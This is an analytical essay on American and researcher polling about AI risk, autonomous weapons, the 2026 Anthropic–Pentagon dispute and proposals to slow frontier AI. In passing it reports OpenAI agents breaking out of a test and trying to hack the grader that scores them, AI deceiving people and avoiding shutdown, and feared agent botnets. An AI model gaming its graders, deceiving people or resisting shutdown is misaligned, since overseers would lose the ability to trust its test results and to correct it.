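People can also lose control without an attack, by handing more and more of their decisions to AI. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The figure was 67% among adults under 50. The Pulse of NH reports that majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (63%) and Republicans (55%) agreed. An even larger share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk in the poll. That question doesn't distinguish a hacker using an AI tool from an AI acting alone, although people had heard of both by October.

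### How the public compares with AI researchers

Researchers' views can only be roughly compared with the public's, because researchers usually answer surveys with a percentage while the public answers polls in words. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

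The median researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. A different group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people can't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Each group saw only one of the questions, so no individual researcher was inconsistent. But the wording affected experts' answers just as it affects everyone else's, which makes the public's contradictions look less damning.

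The median researcher would say that extinction is unlikely, so if the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll meant that it is more likely than not, they are far more pessimistic. But someone who puts the chance at 10% could easily call it a "moderate risk". If Politico's respondents meant that, the 63% who see at least a moderate risk aren't so far from the 38% to 51% of researchers. Nobody can tell which comparison is right without asking the public for probabilities.

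Researchers and the public are much further apart on the benefits. In Grace's survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A typical researcher therefore expects AI to turn out well despite a small chance of disaster, while many members of the public see that chance and don't expect the benefits. Both surveys are old for this field, and researchers may have changed their minds since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

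DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former government officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Because "dozens" is a count rather than a share, it doesn't show how common this view is among officials. People who are already worried about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

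### Are these answers shallow?

Sceptics say that people who tell pollsters AI may end humanity don't really believe it. The best evidence for this comes from The Argument's poll, in which 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters did the first and not the second, so more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. They would probably have ranked AI higher if they really expected extinction.

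AI has also ranked low when people compare it with other possible causes of extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 4% thought AI the most likely cause, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In August 2025, another survey by YouGov (2025) let 1,128 citizens pick up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. These answers suggest that AI isn't the first thing most people think of when they imagine the end of the world, though they may still think it quite dangerous.

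The gap in priorities has a more ordinary explanation than insincerity, and the 6% shows that a sincere belief can have little influence on how someone votes. The Argument's extinction figure has no date, and people who expect a disaster in 50 years still have to pay this month's rent. Voters may also rank issues partly by what they think politicians can do about them. Nuclear war rarely decides elections either, and few people would conclude that the public's fear of it is fake.

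Films are another possible influence on public concern. Most people had seen machines turn on their makers in films long before they used a chatbot, and Millar and Moon expect the *Terminator* films to affect answers about weapons in the same way. Films probably supply the images, but they don't explain why concern rose after March 2025, because *Terminator* was just as famous before. News about real systems and warnings from AI companies are a better explanation for the change. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI executives sincerely believe the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% called such talk a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

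Two polls suggest that ignorance doesn't explain the fear of advanced AI, though both measured knowledge imperfectly. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, as MarketingProfs reports. But some people overstate how much they know. The Future of Life Institute tested respondents' knowledge, and high scorers were more likely than others to see the risks of very advanced AI as a good reason not to develop it. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had read about those behaviours scored higher and also had more reason to worry, so the choice of questions partly explains the result.

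Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes the point, about the Politico poll, that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will wipe people out. That is true, and would be even if most people were unworried. Experiments can test how firmly people hold these opinions by measuring whether arguments change them. A simpler check would be to ask the same people the same question twice, a few months apart. Polls that draw a new sample each time can't show whether the same 27% of people consistently expect extinction or a much larger group expects it on some days and not others.

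## Polls on AI in war and autonomous weapons

In May 2013, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote the questions and published the answers in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. Respondents read that people control drones remotely, but that several nations are developing robotic weapons that make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". YouGov then asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Of the respondents, 55% were opposed (39% strongly), 26% were in favour (10% strongly) and 18% were not sure.

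Carpenter's question described autonomous weapons more clearly than most later ones. She distinguished them from drones, which many people would otherwise have had in mind, and gave no argument for or against the weapons. She did mention that other nations were already developing them, but this could have raised support, so hostile wording is unlikely to explain the 55% opposition.

YouGov also asked about a campaign for a global treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life. The campaign was supported by 53% and opposed by 19%, while 28% were not sure. Carpenter varied the name of the weapons between respondents to see whether the term "killer robot" changed their answers.

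Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva about the reasons respondents gave in their own words. Among the explanations she had sorted so far, about half of the total, the most common reason for favouring the weapons was that they would protect American troops. Many of those who were unsure had misgivings. One thought the weapons were dangerous enough with a human controller, "let alone a robot". Carpenter concluded that most of the unsure would prefer caution. She may be right, but she chose which answers to print, and people asked to explain why they are unsure tend to list their worries.

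Service members, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops opposed them most. This fits poorly with the argument that these weapons protect troops. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so unless YouGov recruited extra troops, the active-duty result comes from about five people. The result for everyone with military ties is more reliable because it comes from many more people.

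### The Ipsos polls

The campaign in Carpenter's question was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch coordinates. The coalition paid Ipsos to survey people in 26 countries in 2018 and 28 countries in 2020. Ipsos had asked nearly the same question in 23 countries in 2017. The figures are percentages of all respondents.

| Survey | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Not sure |
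|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56 | 24 | 19 |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61 | 22 | 17 |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62 | 21 | 17 |

In 2018 Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It explained how these differ from drones and asked how people felt about their use in war. The mention of a UN review hints that something may be wrong with the weapons, but the question is otherwise neutral. Among Americans, 52% were opposed, much the same as in Carpenter's poll.

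When Human Rights Watch published the 2018 results in January 2019, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said that public sentiment was "hardening". Six of the original 23 countries account for about four points of the 5-point rise in opposition if each country counts equally, and opposition in China alone rose by 24 points. The three countries added in 2018, Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, don't explain the rise, because opposition there averaged 61%, the same as the overall figure. Ipsos had also slightly reworded the question. When it repeated the 2018 question unchanged two years later, opposition rose by only one point, so the evidence for hardening is mainly one comparison between two versions of a question.

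Ipsos interviewed people online, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that in ten of the 28 countries surveyed in 2020, the samples represented a richer and better-connected part of the population. The last survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made armed drones a regular part of the news.

Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons what concerned them most. In both 2018 and 2020, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill". The share who said the weapons would be unaccountable was 54% in 2018 and 53% in 2020. In 2020, 42% were worried about technical failures.

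The first of these answers suggests principled opposition, which means rejecting autonomous weapons whatever their results. Fear of technical failure suggests conditional opposition, which could fade if the weapons worked well. But respondents could choose several answers, so it was easy to add a moral reason to a practical one, and in 2020 at least 8% of opponents chose both the moral line and technical failures. The 66% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of opponents who object on principle than to a measurement of it. Those 66% of opponents make up about 41% of everyone Ipsos surveyed.

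### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude in military operations since 2024, according to an April court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

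Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said the company would still not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law currently permits it. He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight doesn't yet exist. But he also wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. His opposition to the weapons was therefore conditional, whereas most opponents in the Ipsos poll chose a moral objection.

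Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the government's case that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei agreed that private companies shouldn't make military decisions, but maintained that Anthropic's limits covered broad types of use and left operational decisions to the armed forces. The Pentagon rejects this distinction because, in its view, a supplier that prohibits any lawful use of its tool is taking a decision away from commanders.

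The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, complained in November that Anthropic bans Claude from battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those bans would be much wider than the two Amodei described. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic described the bans much as the company does, saying they cover "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

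On 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), read it as covering only customers' use of Claude in their Pentagon contracts.

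The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August the California court struck down the one made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system. It ruled that the designation punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The other law covers tampering by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon didn't need to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

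The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons, but Congress has passed no law on the department's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

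### What Americans thought of the dispute

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, paid the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the results. In the survey, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research.

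The 49% suggests that few people want armed forces to use the weapons now, since even among Republicans only 35% chose deployment. It doesn't show that half the country has settled on building the weapons and storing them, because the middle option probably attracted both people who dislike the weapons but accept research as a precaution and people who rather like them but accept a delay.

In the same survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Taken literally, the statement would rule out landmines. One reader of Carpenter's blog post pointed out that these have worked without a human decision for years. Respondents were probably thinking of something more like a robot soldier.

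Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, just after the designation. ARI was not neutral, and disclosed when it released the poll that its vice-president of policy had joined former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision (ARI, 2026). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% said military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can use lethal force, and 12% said it should not.

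ARI's opening question made that answer easier to give by asking whether decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" or be "left entirely" to AI. Hardly anyone would choose the second option. None of the ten questions mentioned a reason to let a machine decide, such as an incoming missile that leaves an officer no time to approve a response.

Answers to another question in the survey suggest that some of the 73% would make exceptions. When asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. The 29% is more than twice the share who opposed a rule requiring approval. About one American in six therefore accepted that a machine may sometimes decide alone but did not oppose a rule against it. Some of them may have been careless or confused, because the question called for a yes or no but offered "agree"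 and "disagree". Others may want approval to be the rule, with exceptions for emergencies. A majority still opposes machines deciding alone, but 57% is a better estimate of its size than 73%.

People were less united on whether a company should be able to impose such limits. In ITIF's poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access. In a March poll by The Economist and YouGov, 44% said companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants.

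Democrats and Republicans differed much more in the second poll. In ITIF's survey, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans backed a company's right to set restrictions, compared with 64% and 24% in The Economist's. Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. The wording could also explain part of the change. ITIF gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban, which would have made restrictions more appealing to people who dislike either.

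People can support limits set by AI companies without trusting the companies. When ITIF asked people whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies and 14% chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most common choice, at 22%, and 25% weren't sure. ARI asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Negotiating limits was favoured by 41%, compared with 12% for forcing the company to comply and 16% for banning it from doing business in the country. But 31% weren't sure, and ARI didn't offer the obvious alternative of buying from another company.

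Only 12% of respondents to ITIF's poll said they had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Overall, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 29% called it necessary for national security. People who knew of the dispute were more likely to have an opinion and were more closely split, at 50% to 35%.

### If other countries build them first

The largest change in opinion comes from a poll taken a year before the dispute. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries by 48% to 39%. When Gallup asked what they would think if other nations developed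 the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25%.

Opposition fell by 16 points, or about a third, when respondents imagined their country being behind. The two thirds who remained opposed are close to the share of Ipsos's opponents who said the weapons cross a moral line, but they may not all object on moral grounds. Someone who thinks the weapons will malfunction has no reason to want them just because another country has adopted them.

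The condition in Gallup's question was already close to reality. Human Rights Watch wrote in January 2019 that Russia, China, Israel, South Korea and the United States were investing heavily in weapons with less human control. Respondents who already knew this should have considered it in their original answer. The shift suggests that many people had not considered it, or that they were responding to the word "first", which implies that the United States has fallen behind.

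Merely mentioning other countries doesn't always have this effect. Carpenter's respondents had just read that several nations were developing autonomous weapons, and 55% still opposed them. But she asked about using the weapons in war, while Gallup asked about developing them, and people may want their country to have a weapon without wanting it to be used.

ITIF's survey, conducted by Morning Consult, had a similar result. In it, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to defend against "enemies who might use them", even without deploying them. Millar and Moon warn that mentioning enemies can raise support for any weapon, but there is little sign of that here. When ITIF's other question offered a choice of policies, 70% chose either research alone or deployment, so most Americans seem willing to support research whether or not the question mentions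 enemies.

A fear of falling behind would make sense, since 87% of people in Gallup's poll thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, though only 43% called it very likely. Americans were divided on whether AI will make risks to national security better (37%) or worse (41%). They were more positive about specific military tasks that don't involve firing weapons, and 41% expected AI to improve the detection of threats.

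### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Anthropic's refusal. American forces used AI heavily from the start. The Pentagon's chief AI officer wrote in June that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting program, used Claude to help rank targets. Hegseth told senators in May that humans make the decisions and AI "is not making lethal decisions".

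In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, which Mother Jones reported in September, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war. The magazine also reported that almost two thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". These figures can't all be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Either way, a large majority had heard little or nothing about it.

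By Hegseth's account, the forces in Iran kept a human in the loop, which is what 73% of ARI's respondents wanted. But 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Several officers may have worked at once, and some may have had hours to check a target. Neither ITIF nor ARI asked how long a person should have to consider each strike, or whether approving a machine's recommendation after a glance counts as human control. Their polls therefore don't show whether people who want a person to make the final decision would be satisfied with what happened in Iran or appalled by it.

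Americans have grown more sceptical of the military's use of AI, according to Vlădescu's account of the latest Reagan National Defense Survey, *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA* (2026). The Reagan Institute surveyed 2,508 adults on 4–12 November 2026. The change may have as much to do with the military as with AI, since people who lose confidence in the armed forces have less reason to trust them with a new technology. The share of Americans with a great deal of trust in the military was 70% in 2018, and fell from 49% to 41% in a year, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Approval of military action against Iran also fell, from 54% in June to 45% in November.

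Small changes in the answers to this survey's AI questions could also be due to chance. The Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) asked only half its respondents most of the questions, so the results for those questions had a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the 2026 survey did the same, a change between the two would have to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

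## The case for careful development and how the public weighs it

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about particular uses of AI. On 12 September 2026 the company's chief executive went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. The general argument for careful development has three premises and a conclusion:

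1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause would be impossible to undo.
2. The methods for checking whether an AI system is safe lag behind what the systems can do.
3. Delay would cost less than one of those harms.
4. Developers should therefore slow down until the methods catch up.

Human extinction is the clearest example of a harm that nobody could undo, and a permanent loss of control would be another. The Straits Times reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and that another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Amodei's most specific warning is that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from that, so it is weak support for the first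 premise, though he expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test in July. Amodei points out that they tried to hack the "grader", the software scoring them. A safety test is of little use if the system can tamper with the result. He also thinks that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helps build its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes the end point as an AI that designs its successor with no human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Some critics doubted that this was close, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

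Governments move even more slowly than safety researchers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that developers would use the extra time well. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 failed on this point because models were then so weak that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would spend the time on, including testing and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Nobody has measured how much safer this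 would make AI, so any estimate is a matter of judgement.

### What delay would cost

Delay is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where Δ*p* is the amount by which delay lowers the probability of the harm, *L* is how bad the harm would be, and *C* is the cost of waiting.

The most serious drawback of delaying AI is that patients could die before a cure arrives. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

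About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Even if AI would have saved all of them, which is much too generous an assumption, a rough calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would need the year to remove about a thirteenth of the danger. Someone who puts the danger at 0.5% would reject the delay, since even removing the danger entirely wouldn't be enough. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay, and the people AI could lift out of poverty, who would strengthen the case for speed.

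A slowdown would have economic costs too. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main reason American share prices rose over the past year, despite the war with Iran and surging energy prices. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 1% on 14 September, but oil had also reached $110 a barrel, so the fall doesn't measure what investors thought of a slowdown. Existing models would remain in use during a slowdown, and businesses that have barely begun to use them could keep finding ways to do so before the next generation arrived.

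### Rivals and their weapons

The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If one country holds back and a less careful one builds the most capable systems first, the restraint could increase the danger, which would make Δ*p* negative. No comparison of losses could then justify the delay.

Trump relied on a simpler version. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. Anthropic itself has made a similar case in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression on a huge scale.

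Trump's slogan assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built. The kind of problem the two countries face depends on whether that is true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies, and it fits countries too. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down means little because each side gains by breaking it.

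If an uncontrolled AI would ruin its maker along with everyone else, each country would prefer to slow down as long as it could be sure that the other was doing the same. The difficulty would be trusting each other, which inspections could make easier. It is uncertain how to enforce a slowdown. Scientific American notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates monitoring. However, a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide.

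Autonomous weapons strengthen the case for slowing an arms race but also for not falling behind in one, and Amodei's views reflect both. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his fear of billions of armed drones choosing whom to kill and his alarm that China's government might get ahead in AI. In January he urged great caution in developing autonomous weapons, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), while arguing that the United States shouldn't help China's AI industry by selling it chips.

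The two reasons conflict only when restraint is one-sided. If both armies slow down, each has more time to test its weapons and less reason to take officers out of the decision to fire. If only one does, its soldiers may face drones they can't match. Arms control is harder for these drones than for nuclear missiles, because inspectors can count missiles, while the difference between a drone that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software.

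### Who wanted what in 2026

Employees of the AI companies asked for the least. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Reece (2026) quotes a passage from the letter about having "the option to buy time". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but were not asking to slow down now.

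That made the letter easy to support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his blog, thezvi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked for much more. On 3 September they announced a forthcoming bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The idea had wide support among activists. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that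 an open letter against superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, had over 50,000 signatories. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower bar than outperforming people at nearly everything, and a lawyer could argue that some of today's systems already meet it. The definition also includes any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most supporters of a ban have in mind.

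Amodei's position lies between the letter and the bill. He wanted companies to slow down now, but not to stop training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own staff have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find a way to verify it.

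Trump dismissed all this and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", although he accepted that there should be some regulation. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He also argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). Vice President Vance was milder and acknowledged that the risks need thought. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development, but offered no slowdown of its own.

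The White House took some of the steps Amodei wanted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with a voluntary accord that encouraged arrangements similar to his embedded evaluators, and with steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei published that second essay on 30 November and announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to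 safety and security work. He also proposed a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model that was too dangerous.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. By those figures, an industry-wide delay of six weeks would shrink the American lead by between a ninth and a quarter if China didn't slow down too. The "extra year or two" he hoped for in September would eliminate it. His claim that coordinated pacing needn't end the American lead therefore depends on China agreeing to slow down, or on export controls that hold it back.

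Some people who want more caution were unimpressed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi on 3 December, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that the safety standards it is aiming for are still far too low.

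### Why nearly everyone agrees with careful management

In 2017 the European Commission asked people in the European Union, in its Eurobarometer survey, whether they agreed that robots and AI are technologies that require careful management. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe adapted the question for a survey of Americans, which they published in 2019 with GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. Large majorities agreed in both surveys.

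Few people could disagree with the statement, because hardly anyone favours careless management. Trump, who accepts some regulation, and Sanders, who wants a ban, could both sincerely agree with it. So could an engineer who thinks her company's existing checks are careful enough. Agreeing is also easy because the item doesn't mention anything people would have to give up in return, and the agree-disagree format makes acquiescence likely. The responses do show that very few people thought AI needed no oversight at all.

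### What people would give up

The polls from autumn 2026 are more useful because some of them attach a price to caution. The table gives percentages of American adults.

| Poll, 2026 | What the pollster asked about | More cautious answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September | Which matters more for the United States | 73 safe and responsible development | 23 staying ahead of the world |
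| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September | Slowing down AI development | 55 good | 13 bad |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Pausing AI development | 48 pause | 31 continue, 22 don't know |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86 support | 9 oppose |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | What US companies should do | 30 stop until safety can be evaluated, 47 slow down | 23 other two options or no opinion |
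| AP-NORC, before the November midterms | Speed of AI development | 64 too fast | 27 about right, 8 too slow |

The 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll who support the standards "even if it slows down AI development" include many people who already want a slowdown, since the Associated Press reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast. Their support doesn't show that they would accept a sacrifice. But even if everyone in the 64% supported the standards, another 22% of Americans would have to support them without thinking that AI is moving too fast. That is about six in ten of the remaining 36%, for whom a slowdown could be a sacrifice. The two figures come from different polls, so this is approximate, but it suggests that support for standards extends well beyond people who want AI to slow down anyway.

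In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, respondents weighed safety against a more serious drawback, the possibility that the United States would fall behind. They chose safety by 50 points, although "safely and responsibly" is an attractive phrase and the question didn't specify how far the country might fall behind. The AP-NORC poll found similar priorities without forcing a choice. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

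Support for a pause is weaker and depends heavily on the answers offered. In the Politico poll reported by The Blaze, 48% wanted to pause AI development. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop. Some of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have settled for a slowdown. In total, 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with the 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who called slowing down good. Most of that gap may come from people without a firm view, since 32% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer. Among those who took a side, 81% called slowing down good.

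Republicans are less cautious than Democrats but don't share Trump's confidence. In the Politico poll, 58% of people on the left wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. People on the right were split 44% to 40%, which is too close to call if they made up about a third of the sample. About half of Republicans and about three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

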